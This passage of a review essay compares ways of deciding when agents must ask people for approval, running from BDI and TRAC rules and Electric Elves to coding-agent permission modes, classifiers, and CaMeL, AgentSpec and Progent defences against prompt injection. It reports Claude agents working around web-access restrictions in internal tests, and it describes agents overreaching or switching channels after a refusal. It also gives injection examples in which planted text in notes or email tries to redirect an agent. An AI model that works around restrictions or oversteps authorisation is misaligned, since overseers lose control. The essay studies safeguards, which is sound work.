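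Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of cases or the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic's report therefore shows that an LLM agent may work around a restriction, but not how often.

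Most of the cases were found in a transcript review that began in July 2026. The transcripts showed what Claude had done, but they were reviewed only after it had acted. According to Rijo, Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches this behaviour. Anthropic reports that the software blocked every case the company described.

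A BDI agent can also work around a refusal in a way its overseer didn't intend. If the host refuses the phone call, the Jason program treats this like any other failure and tries email. But the overseer can see the email plan beforehand and delete it. With an LLM agent, she has to consider everything its tools could do, including combinations no one has tried.

Suppose the manager rejects the agent's draft email because she has decided to tell the colleague in person. The agent may conclude that she objects only to email, and put the new time in the colleague's calendar instead. The same workaround would be helpful if the mail server were down. The manager can add "don't contact her at all", but the model may not follow that instruction any more reliably than it follows a plan. She could also have the host withhold every tool that might reach the colleague, but she would have to think of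 them all.

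## When an agent must ask a person: TRAC, Electric Elves and coding agents

The manager would not have to think of every way to reach the colleague if the agent asked her before using any of them. But an agent that asks about everything saves her little time, so there has to be a way to decide which choices it should ask about. In the early 2000s, one research group had the supervisor write rules for this, and another had the agent calculate whether asking was worth the delay. Today's coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, rely on rules, the developer's approval clicks and, increasingly, a second model.

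### TRAC: rules for when to ask

TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities) was SRI International's framework for supervising a team of BDI agents. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes it and a prototype, TIGER, in which a person directs simulated trucks and helicopters after a hurricane in Central America. The agents ran on PRS. Their plan libraries covered the whole job, so by default they worked without help, and the supervisor wrote rules for the exceptions.

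| Kind of rule | Example | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy preference | Contact aid organisations for information before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast | When the interpreter compares the applicable plans |
| Permission | Get permission before abandoning a survey with a priority above 3 | After the interpreter has picked a plan, but before it adopts it |
| Consultation | Consult the supervisor on where to put staging bases | When the interpreter fills in a plan's variables |

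A permission rule lets the supervisor veto an action, and a consultation rule lets her make the choice. A strategy preference settles the choice in advance, so the agent doesn't need to ask her.

The rules refer to plans by labels. A programmer tags each plan with features, such as "Abandon" or "Postpone", and names the roles that its variables play. A permission rule combines such a description with a context, which can mention the agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it is already carrying out. In simplified form, the rule "seek permission to abandon survey tasks requested by the Ops Manager" looks like this:

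```
Agent context
   Goal:     a survey requested by OpsManager
Needs permission
   Feature:  Abandon
   Role:     Current-Task, where its type is SURVEY
```

Because the rule names a feature and not a particular plan, it also covers plans that programmers add later. If the manager's agent worked this way, a programmer could add the tag "Contact" to every plan that reaches the colleague, and one permission rule would cover phone, mail and calendar. The rule would miss any plan the programmer forgot to tag.

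TIGER enforced permission rules with metalevel plans. The interpreter found the applicable plans and ranked them as usual. If a permission rule matched the top plan, the agent asked the supervisor. If she refused, the interpreter moved to the next plan, continuing until it found one that was allowed or ran out of plans.

Suppose a supervisor's rule requires a truck to ask her before it abandons a survey. While the truck is surveying a road, a second task arrives, and its top plan is to abandon the survey. It asks, and the supervisor refuses. Its next plan is to postpone the survey, which the rule doesn't cover, so the truck drives off without asking again. The supervisor could have prevented this by reading the remaining plans beforehand and adding "Postpone" to her rule.

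### When the supervisor's rules conflict

Preferences can contradict each other, unlike permission rules, which all require the agent to ask a person when they cover the same plan. Myers and Morley (2002) explain in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* that TRAC first used preferences as a filter, which removed every plan that violated one. If one preference recommended a plan and another forbade it, the filter could leave the agent with no plan.

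They replaced the filter with a score. Each preference has a weight, and a plan's score is the total weight of the preferences it satisfies minus the total weight of those it violates. Suppose a truck on a survey receives a report of a medical emergency that affects eight people. It can put the emergency in its queue or ignore it. One preference is to take on medical emergencies that involve more than five people (weight 5), and another is to ignore new tasks during a survey (weight 3). Queueing scores 5 − 3 = 2 and ignoring scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the truck queues the emergency.

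The supervisor probably wanted the truck to leave at once. But the immediate-response plan requires a free vehicle, so it isn't applicable and the agent can't select it, whatever its score. Myers and Morley therefore let the agent combine existing plans into new candidates, such as pausing the survey and then responding to the emergency. TIGER considered such a candidate only if the current task was not nearly finished, the new task had at least as high a priority, and some preference recommended the new plan.

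In the example, pausing the survey also scores 2, because it too counts as adopting the emergency. A third preference against putting off emergencies, with a weight of 4, would raise the immediate response to 6 and lower queueing to −2. Anyone can work out these scores from the rules, but a supervisor who adds a rule with one situation in mind may change the agent's choice in others. The truck may now interrupt a task she assigned. Myers and Morley considered referring each such case to her, but warned that in some domains the referrals would be frequent enough to become a burden.

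TIGER, an early prototype in a simulator, showed that a BDI interpreter could apply such rules. Its designers did not report how many questions a supervisor received or how well she answered them.

### Electric Elves: learning when to ask

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system of assistants that researchers at the University of Southern California used themselves. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations, order lunch and track its user's location. Its hardest regular task was judging whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew best, but might be too busy to answer while colleagues waited in the meeting room.

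The first version of Friday learned from examples. Each time a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked its user what they wanted to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to learn two decision trees, which are sets of branching tests. It used one tree to choose the action and the other to decide whether to ask.

Early tests looked promising. But when the second tree told Friday to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, and so did everybody at the meeting. The team added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped, but once the system ran around the clock, there were some serious mistakes:

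- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another reached the time limit and cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's own Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The third Friday agent was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule ignored the annoyance to everyone else and treated each postponement separately. Scerri and colleagues thought that the decision trees might eventually have learned to handle all these cases, but only from a very large number of examples.

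### Weighing a delay against a mistake

The replacement let Friday plan a sequence of moves, which Scerri and colleagues call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H means that the human has control and A that the agent does. H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide". A third move, D, changes the arrangements to gain time, for example by postponing the meeting by 15 minutes.

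Friday picks the strategy with the highest expected value. If it asks the user and takes back control at time *T*, that value is

*EU* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *P*(*t*) [*Q<sub>H</sub>*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + Pr(no answer by *T*) × [*Q<sub>A</sub>*(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

*P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*. *Q<sub>H</sub>* and *Q<sub>A</sub>* are the expected values of the user's and the agent's decisions, and each is lower when mistakes are more likely or more serious. *W*(*t*) is the value lost by keeping everyone waiting until *t*.

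This made-up example counts time in five-minute blocks. The user's decision is worth 50 points and Friday's is worth 15. The total penalty for waiting is 2 points after five minutes, and it quadruples with each further block, to 8, 32 and 128. A user at her desk has a 60% chance of answering in each block, and a user with only a handheld device has an 8% chance. These chances roughly match the project's response times, which averaged five minutes at a workstation and an hour on a handheld.

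For a user at her desk, H(5)A is worth 0.6 × (50 − 2) + 0.4 × (15 − 2) = 34. The other strategies work out as follows:

| Strategy | User at her desk | User with a handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Ask, and decide after 5 minutes | 34.0 | 15.8 |
| Ask, and decide after 10 minutes | 40.0 | 12.9 |
| Ask, and decide after 15 minutes | 39.5 | −5.1 |

Friday should therefore give the first user ten minutes and the second only five. If a mistake would be more serious, so that Friday's own decision is worth only 5 points, Friday should wait longer. At the desk, 15 minutes is then slightly better than ten (38.9 against 38.4).

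Waiting indefinitely for an answer is a bad strategy even when the user is at her desk. The chance that she won't answer within 15 minutes is only 6%, but the harm from delay grows faster than that chance shrinks. Scerri and colleagues' own estimates show the same pattern. For a small meeting with the user in the office, they valued an immediate decision by the agent, Friday, at 14.8, asking first and then deciding at 41.9, and waiting indefinitely at −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding at once.

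Postponing the meeting is most useful when the user is moderately likely to answer. The extra time makes little difference if the user would answer quickly anyway or is very unlikely to answer at all.

People also move around, so Friday can't settle on one strategy at the start. The team used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when the results of actions are uncertain. For each meeting, it distinguished 2,800 possible states, based on factors such as the time, the user's location and any response so far, and calculated the best action in each. The model's penalties ruled out a fourth postponement of the same meeting.

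Users could add rules, such as forbidding Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. If Friday had already told the others whether its user would come, another rule made it ask five minutes before the meeting. Friday then looked for the best strategy that satisfied all the rules. These constraints resemble TRAC's permission rules, but they supplement a calculation that decides when to ask in every other case.

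### Seven months with Friday

Ten people in the research group used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. The agents also ran auctions to choose speakers for the group's research meetings. They picked the speaker in five of seven cases and left the other two to a person. Those two involved unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

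After the change of method, no Friday repeated any of the four mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. The group sent very few emails about delayed meetings. However, people felt they had less privacy because their locations were on a web page, and some came to meetings a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

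This is fairly good evidence that the new method fixed the old one's worst faults. It's weaker evidence of how the system would do in other offices, because the users included its designers, who had a strong interest in making it work.

For an overseer, Friday's policy was predictable but not easy to adjust. Anyone could look up what Friday would do in a given state, but its choices depended on costs that the designers had estimated. As the team raised the cost of moving a meeting, Friday asked its user more often at first and then less often. It didn't need to ask when the cost was low enough to move the meeting safely, or high enough to clearly rule out moving it. So a supervisor who raised the cost to get more questions might have got fewer.

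Tambe and Myers later worked together on the problem. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes user-based from agent-based autonomy. TRAC, in which the supervisor writes the rules, seems to be user-based, and Electric Elves is agent-based. Coding agents combine the two.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the product's earlier default, which was to ask before every file change and shell command. Developers can adjust this with rules that match tool calls by pattern. The host runs a call that matches an allow rule, prompts the developer if it matches an ask rule, and blocks it if it matches a deny rule.

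As with TRAC's rules, a person can read these rules in advance, and the host applies them whatever the model writes. But TRAC's labels describe what a plan is for, whereas a pattern matches only the text of a command. The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts with `python`, including one that runs a program to delete files or send mail.

Even an accurate description of a command may not be enough for a developer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie elsewhere. Before approving an upload, for example, the developer needs to know that the file contains a customer list.

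Some agents also offer plan review, in which the developer approves a plan before work starts. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) borrows from BDI agents and treats human approval as a possible filter between a candidate goal and an intention. Plan review comes at about that point, whereas a prompt to approve a command appears only after the model has chosen its next step. Approving a plan constrains an LLM agent less than the comparison suggests, because the agent may not follow the plan.

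### How often developers say yes

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The gap suggests that people think harder about a plan, which they see once, than about the fiftieth command. But a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. A developer may also reject a safe plan because she prefers another design.

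Many developers turn the questions off altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

Developers also give the agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%.

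Anthropic infers that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show that these users catch dangerous actions. Users interrupted most often to add missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption can also come too late, because a person watching a command run may not see the damage until it is done.

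### Approval fatigue

Researchers knew about this problem long before LLM agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites earlier findings that few people read or understood permission screens when installing software, and that people more readily accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate.

The prompts are part of the cause. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed how agents ask for approval and found that most prompts in commercial products show only the command, on a single line. Some contain only the question "Allow this action?" Developers get more information when they approve a plan or a file edit, for which the agent can show the changed lines.

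*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. Because the study covered only incidents, it can't show how often automatic approval does no harm.

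Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Practitioners decided what to let an agent do based on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They were most reluctant to allow destructive actions, privileged access and the use of sensitive data. But time pressure and trust also affected how closely they checked actions, so Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals, which may simply reflect fatigue, as a lasting preference.

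They also recommend separate ways to reject one action and to rule out a whole approach. The second would suit a manager who doesn't want the colleague contacted at all, but the host would still need a way, such as TRAC's labels, to recognise every means of contact.

Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its user's request. Salerno and colleagues report that 113 participants supervised a simulated day of the agent's actions by approving each one, using automated review by a model, or writing their own rules. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time. This may be partly because a rule can be set to "ask",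 which sends the decision back to the same person.

### A classifier that approves for the person

In August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most of its subscribers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it sorts tool calls:

1. Calls that only read files or search them go ahead, as do calls that match the user's narrower allow rules. Auto mode ignores rules as broad as `Bash(python:*)`.
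2. File edits inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them later.
3. A classifier, itself an LLM, judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and work that the agent hands to another agent.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and left out tool results because they might contain planted instructions. The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, not just whether it would help with the task. For example, a user who says "clean up old branches" has not authorised the agent to delete every matching branch on a shared server.

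It works in two stages. A quick first check blocks calls when in doubt, and stops 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second check reconsiders only the calls that the first one flagged, cutting that figure to 0.4%, but it also lets through more of the dangerous calls. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the two stages together missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

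Anthropic compared auto mode with human review in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked the command in 937 cases (89%), while 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. In 800 cases, auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in six, the tester rejected a command that auto mode allowed. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

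Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own work was at risk, and the low overall figure may understate how well people do at work. Low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, since the stakes were just as low at the start, and the decline fits the independent evidence on fatigue.

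Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Developers chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

These percentages don't show that the change also makes it harder for an overseer to predict which actions will be allowed. She can tell what an allow or deny rule will do by reading it, but she can only test the classifier on examples. Auto mode does have "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation, which the classifier is designed never to approve and which administrators can extend. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it changes important production systems.

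### Unanswered questions

The three systems differ in what triggers a question and what the person sees, but they differ most in what they do when the person does not answer.

| | TRAC | Electric Elves | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the question? | A supervisor's rule that matches the agent's chosen plan or an open variable | A calculation that asking is worth the wait, or a user's rule | A rule or default setting, repeated blocks by the classifier, or the model's own decision to ask |
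| What is the person shown? | Not specified | A choice of actions, such as postponing the meeting | Usually a command, sometimes a plan or the changed lines of a file |
| What if nobody answers? | Not specified | Friday buys time or decides for itself | A prompt waits. In auto mode, an unattended run ends if the classifier blocks too many calls |

The model's own questions are a trigger that neither older system had. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and that on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Most of these stops had little to do with safety. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. An overseer can't rely on these questions as she can on a rule, because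 the model may fail to notice that it should ask.

Myers and Morley left the interface design for later and did not describe what an agent should do if its supervisor never replied. Their rules could avoid some of these cases, because a rule's context can include the agent's beliefs. One of their examples requires the agent to consult on the location of staging bases only while it is in radio contact; otherwise, it chooses the location itself. That may be acceptable for a staging base, but if a permission rule for a dangerous action had the same condition, the supervisor would lose her veto whenever the radio broke.

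When auto mode blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. If it is running unattended and cannot ask, it ends the process. These limits prevent the agent from retrying endlessly until the classifier allows a call, but they can leave a job half done.

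Ending the process is a sensible default for most programming, where a delay seldom does much harm. It would be a poor default for the manager's message, because the colleague would turn up at the wrong time. Sending the message without approval could be worse if the manager had a reason to hold it back. Friday's designers had met both problems, first when it waited forever and then when it acted after five minutes regardless of the risk. They solved this by looking for a step that caused little disruption and kept both options open, such as a short postponement. A coding agent can often do the same by making its changes in a separate copy of the project, where they affect nobody until the developer returns and accepts them.

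## CaMeL and AgentSpec: plans and rules kept outside the model

CaMeL and AgentSpec leave more of the decision to ordinary code than Claude Code's auto mode does. In CaMeL, an LLM writes its whole plan as a program, and an interpreter checks each step as it runs the program. AgentSpec lets the LLM choose one step at a time, as usual, but checks each step against written rules before the step takes effect.

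### A program written before the agent reads anything

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that defends against prompt injection. In such an attack, an LLM treats instructions in outside text, such as a calendar invitation, as if they came from its user. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) traces the design to a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two LLMs. The privileged LLM plans the work from the user's request. The quarantined LLM reads files, mail and web pages but has no tools, and the privileged LLM never receives its answers.

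In Debenedetti and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain his address and the document's name. The privileged LLM might write this program, in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes    = find_file("notes of last meeting")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
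address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, body="Here it is.", attachment=document)
```

The interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value that comes from an untrusted one is untrusted too. If other people can edit the notes, the tags might look like this:

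| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that others can edit | People who were at the meeting |
| `title`, `address` | The notes, through the quarantined LLM | People who were at the meeting |
| `document` | The company's drive, under a title from the notes | Anyone the owner has shared it with |
| `body` | The program itself | Anyone |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy. The policy is a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. An example policy in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

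Suppose the policy for `send_email` requires the recipient to be trusted and allowed to read the attachment. Bob's address came from the notes, so the interpreter prompts the user to confirm it unless it is already on her list of trusted addresses. She has nothing else to confirm, because the address is the only value that somebody else could have changed.

If someone plants a sentence in the notes telling the assistant to forward the user's inbox, the program will not do so, because the privileged LLM wrote it before the interpreter opened the notes and no line in it forwards mail. The planted text can still change what the quarantined LLM returns. If the quarantined LLM returns a different address, which was a weakness of Willison's original pattern, CaMeL's check on the recipient catches it. If it returns the title of another document, the check on readers stops the email unless Bob is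 allowed to read that document, in which case he receives the wrong one.

This kind of tracking is difficult in an ordinary LLM agent. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that LLMs paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so a tool call may contain nothing that a program could match to its source. Outside text can also influence which tool the model picks without appearing in the call. CaMeL avoids much of this difficulty by keeping outside data in variables that the privileged LLM can name but not read. Some influence remains if the program has branches. For example, if the program phones Bob when the notes contain "urgent", anyone who can edit the notes can trigger that phone call.

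### Compared with a BDI plan and a facilitator

CaMeL's program is closer to a BDI agent's intention than to an LLM agent's stated plan, because the interpreter executes it directly. If an overseer deletes the last line, which sends the email, the email isn't sent.

A developer writes a BDI plan and can test it once before the agent uses it many times, whereas the LLM writes a new CaMeL program for each request, and possibly nobody reads it before it runs. If the notes don't contain Bob's address, a Jason agent can fall back on a plan that looks in the staff directory. CaMeL's interpreter can do so only if the LLM included that fallback in the program or repairs the program afterwards.

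In Nowaczyk's terms, CaMeL's policies are monitors, which check a plan as it runs. The basic design has no filter to check the whole program before it runs, but a developer could easily add one because the program is available before any tool is called.

Like OAA's facilitator, CaMeL's interpreter stands between the request and the tools and applies rules that people can read. But the facilitator chose which agent would do the work, whereas in CaMeL the LLM chooses the tool when it writes the program. An overseer can read that choice in advance but can't derive it from a rule. The interpreter controls single requests better than the facilitator did, since it can hold one email until the user approves it. CaMeL's tags trace each argument to its source, while OAA's context labels traced a message to the request that caused it.

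### Success and cost on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a simulated environment with 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks that they can run with or without planted instructions. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran it on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters).

| Average over 15 models | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
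| Tasks completed when there was no attack | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 16.7% | 0.14% |
| Tokens per run | 28,000 | 93,700 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks, partly because small models often can't write the programs. Even with up to ten rounds of repairs, the final program failed to run in more than 15% of cases for eight of the 15 models, and in 68% of cases for one of them.

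Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the 97 tasks with no attacks present. It completed 49. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 others, and in 22 more, the program broke no rule but didn't do what the user wanted. The researchers did not report how many tasks the same model completes without CaMeL.

Other results vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and let none of 629 attacks succeed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67%. The completion rate evidently depends heavily on the model and the set-up, so none of these figures shows a fixed loss caused by the design.

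CaMeL is also slow. According to *AttriGuard* (2026), runs under attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the averages were 105 and 14 seconds. A delay of two or three minutes may not matter for a message about a moved meeting, but a customer in a support chat would probably give up.

Tracking can add less overhead in a narrower setting. *Flowsh* (2026) builds it into the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands. In its tests, this increased running time by 25–34% and token use by 24–55%. *Flowsh* also warns that a system that blocks violations without letting anyone approve exceptions can stop harmless work.

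### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds the missing filter. It translates the program into states and the possible steps between them, and labels each state with the tools called so far and any untrusted arguments. A model checker then searches every path for a violation. As with BDI agents, this works because the plan is stored in a readable form, in this case outside the LLM.

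One rule for an agent that handles computer security alerts is, in simplified form:

AG ( isolate_host → approval_requested )

AG means "at every point on every path", so the agent may cut a computer off from the network only after it has asked for approval. Under another rule, if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must eventually resolve the ticket or pass it on. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express this second rule, because the interpreter checks them when the program calls a tool, and the agent breaks this rule by never making a call.

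If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns a path through the program that leads to the violation, and the LLM uses that path to revise the program. In the simplest case, the LLM adds a missing request for approval. No tool has run yet, so there is nothing to undo.

The team made seven unsafe versions of a security plan, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified CaMeL rejected one. The team had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL couldn't express, so the test shows which kinds of rule CaMeLoT adds but not how often agents break them.

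Some facts aren't available in advance, such as who will have access to a file when the agent shares it. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo's tools before execution, and left the rest to the interpreter. It treats uncertain data as untrusted and assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

### When the steps depend on what the agent finds

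The request about Bob's document determines all the steps, but a request like "Do what my colleague asks in her latest email" leaves them in the email, which the privileged LLM isn't allowed to read. This restriction protects the user from planted instructions, but it also prevents the agent from following instructions in the email that the user wants followed.

The problem is milder when the LLM can guess what the agent might find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie banner, and at each branch a quarantined model checks whether it is there. The average program for computer use had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo. Roughly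 half of the steps in the average computer-use program were alternatives that the agent never took.

With this method, agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on a test of everyday computer tasks. An attacker still couldn't add a step, but could disguise part of a web page so that the agent took the wrong branch. Policies helped little because a call such as `click(x, y)` has no fixed meaning and could close a banner or delete a file.

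*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which plans one step at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner. The planner can adapt, but if an untrusted file enters the conversation, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks most banking tasks. To avoid this, *APPA* (2026) proposes that the agent inspect untrusted data in a separate, confined conversation and bring back only what passes a check.

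Another gap opens when agents delegate to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL can protect every agent in a group and still fail to protect the group. Suppose a coordinating agent gets text from an agent that reads the notes, and includes that text in a request to a mail agent. The coordinator tagged the text as untrusted, but the mail agent receives it as part of its user's instructions, so the mail agent's privileged LLM reads it.

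Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately, with the tags attached to the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately and 0.0% with the remedy. Agents completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones. That suggests the low completion rates on AgentDojo will improve with better planners, though even a better planner can't plan around the contents of an email it isn't allowed to read.

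### Who writes the policies?

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the risk of approval fatigue and the burden of writing and maintaining CaMeL's policies. Willison, who welcomed the design as the first credible defence he had seen that didn't simply add more AI, also worries about this. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still finds such policies hard to think through.

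Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, expect organisations with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicate and inconsistent policies. They suggest three levels of risk. Reading public or internal data would need only a basic check. Changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if it involved untrusted data. Irreversible or externally visible actions, such as sending Bob's document, would need the full checks and stronger approval. This would reduce prompts, but somebody would still have to assign each tool to a level, and a mistake there would weaken every later check.

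### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and a response

AgentSpec doesn't need a complete plan. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules that a program checks while an ordinary LLM agent runs. Their introductory example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
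```

The rule applies whenever the agent is about to make a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient isn't a family member, the agent has to ask the user first. Other rules can stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the LLM reconsider. Rules can also apply when the agent's surroundings change or when the agent announces that it has finished.

Anyone can read this rule, but its effect depends on `is_to_family_member`, a separate function that a developer writes in Python. If that function compares only first names, a transfer to the wrong Bob goes through, so an overseer has to review the function as well as the rule.

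An AgentSpec rule works much like a permission rule in TRAC, but an LLM agent has no stored goals or labelled plans for the rule to refer to. The rule's conditions can instead use the user's request, the proposed action and what the agent has done so far.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

- A coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those attempts. Of the 89 they let through, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault in question. Without those two categories, the rules caught 91%. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.
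- A simulated household robot carried out as many as 79% of the dangerous instructions in some categories when it had no rules, and none in any category when it had them. One rule stopped it from pouring liquid onto anything that wasn't on a list of objects that may get wet. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- A self-driving system obeyed the law in every run of eight situations in which it had previously broken it.

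Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, whereas the coding agent's tasks took 25 seconds on average. Rules of this kind therefore add far less overhead than CaMeL.

The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the tests, so the results cover dangers that had already been identified. They also had an LLM, OpenAI's o1, write rules from a few examples. Those rules caught 87% of the risky code in new cases and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the robot, about 96% of what they stopped was dangerous, but they caught only 71% of the dangerous cases. Some of o1's rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

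### Progent: permissions that only shrink without approval

AgentSpec allows whatever its rules don't mention, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call that no rule allows. A Progent rule can restrict a call's arguments as well as its name. Before the agent reads anything, an LLM writes a set of permissions for the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more.

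This helps with the kind of request that CaMeL can't plan. Suppose the manager tells her agent to do what her colleague asks in her latest email:

1. The first permissions allow the agent only to find that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the manager's recent mail, posted to her chat account. The LLM proposes permission to read mail, look up the account and post messages. This widens what the agent may do, so it needs approval.
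3. The agent finds the manager's name on the chat system, and the LLM limits posts to that name. This narrows the permissions, so it takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to send the mail elsewhere. If the LLM falls for it and proposes permission to send email, that is another widening, and an approver can refuse it.

An LLM proposes each change, but ordinary code decides whether it widens anything. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that permissions *P* allow, new permissions *P*′ take effect automatically only if

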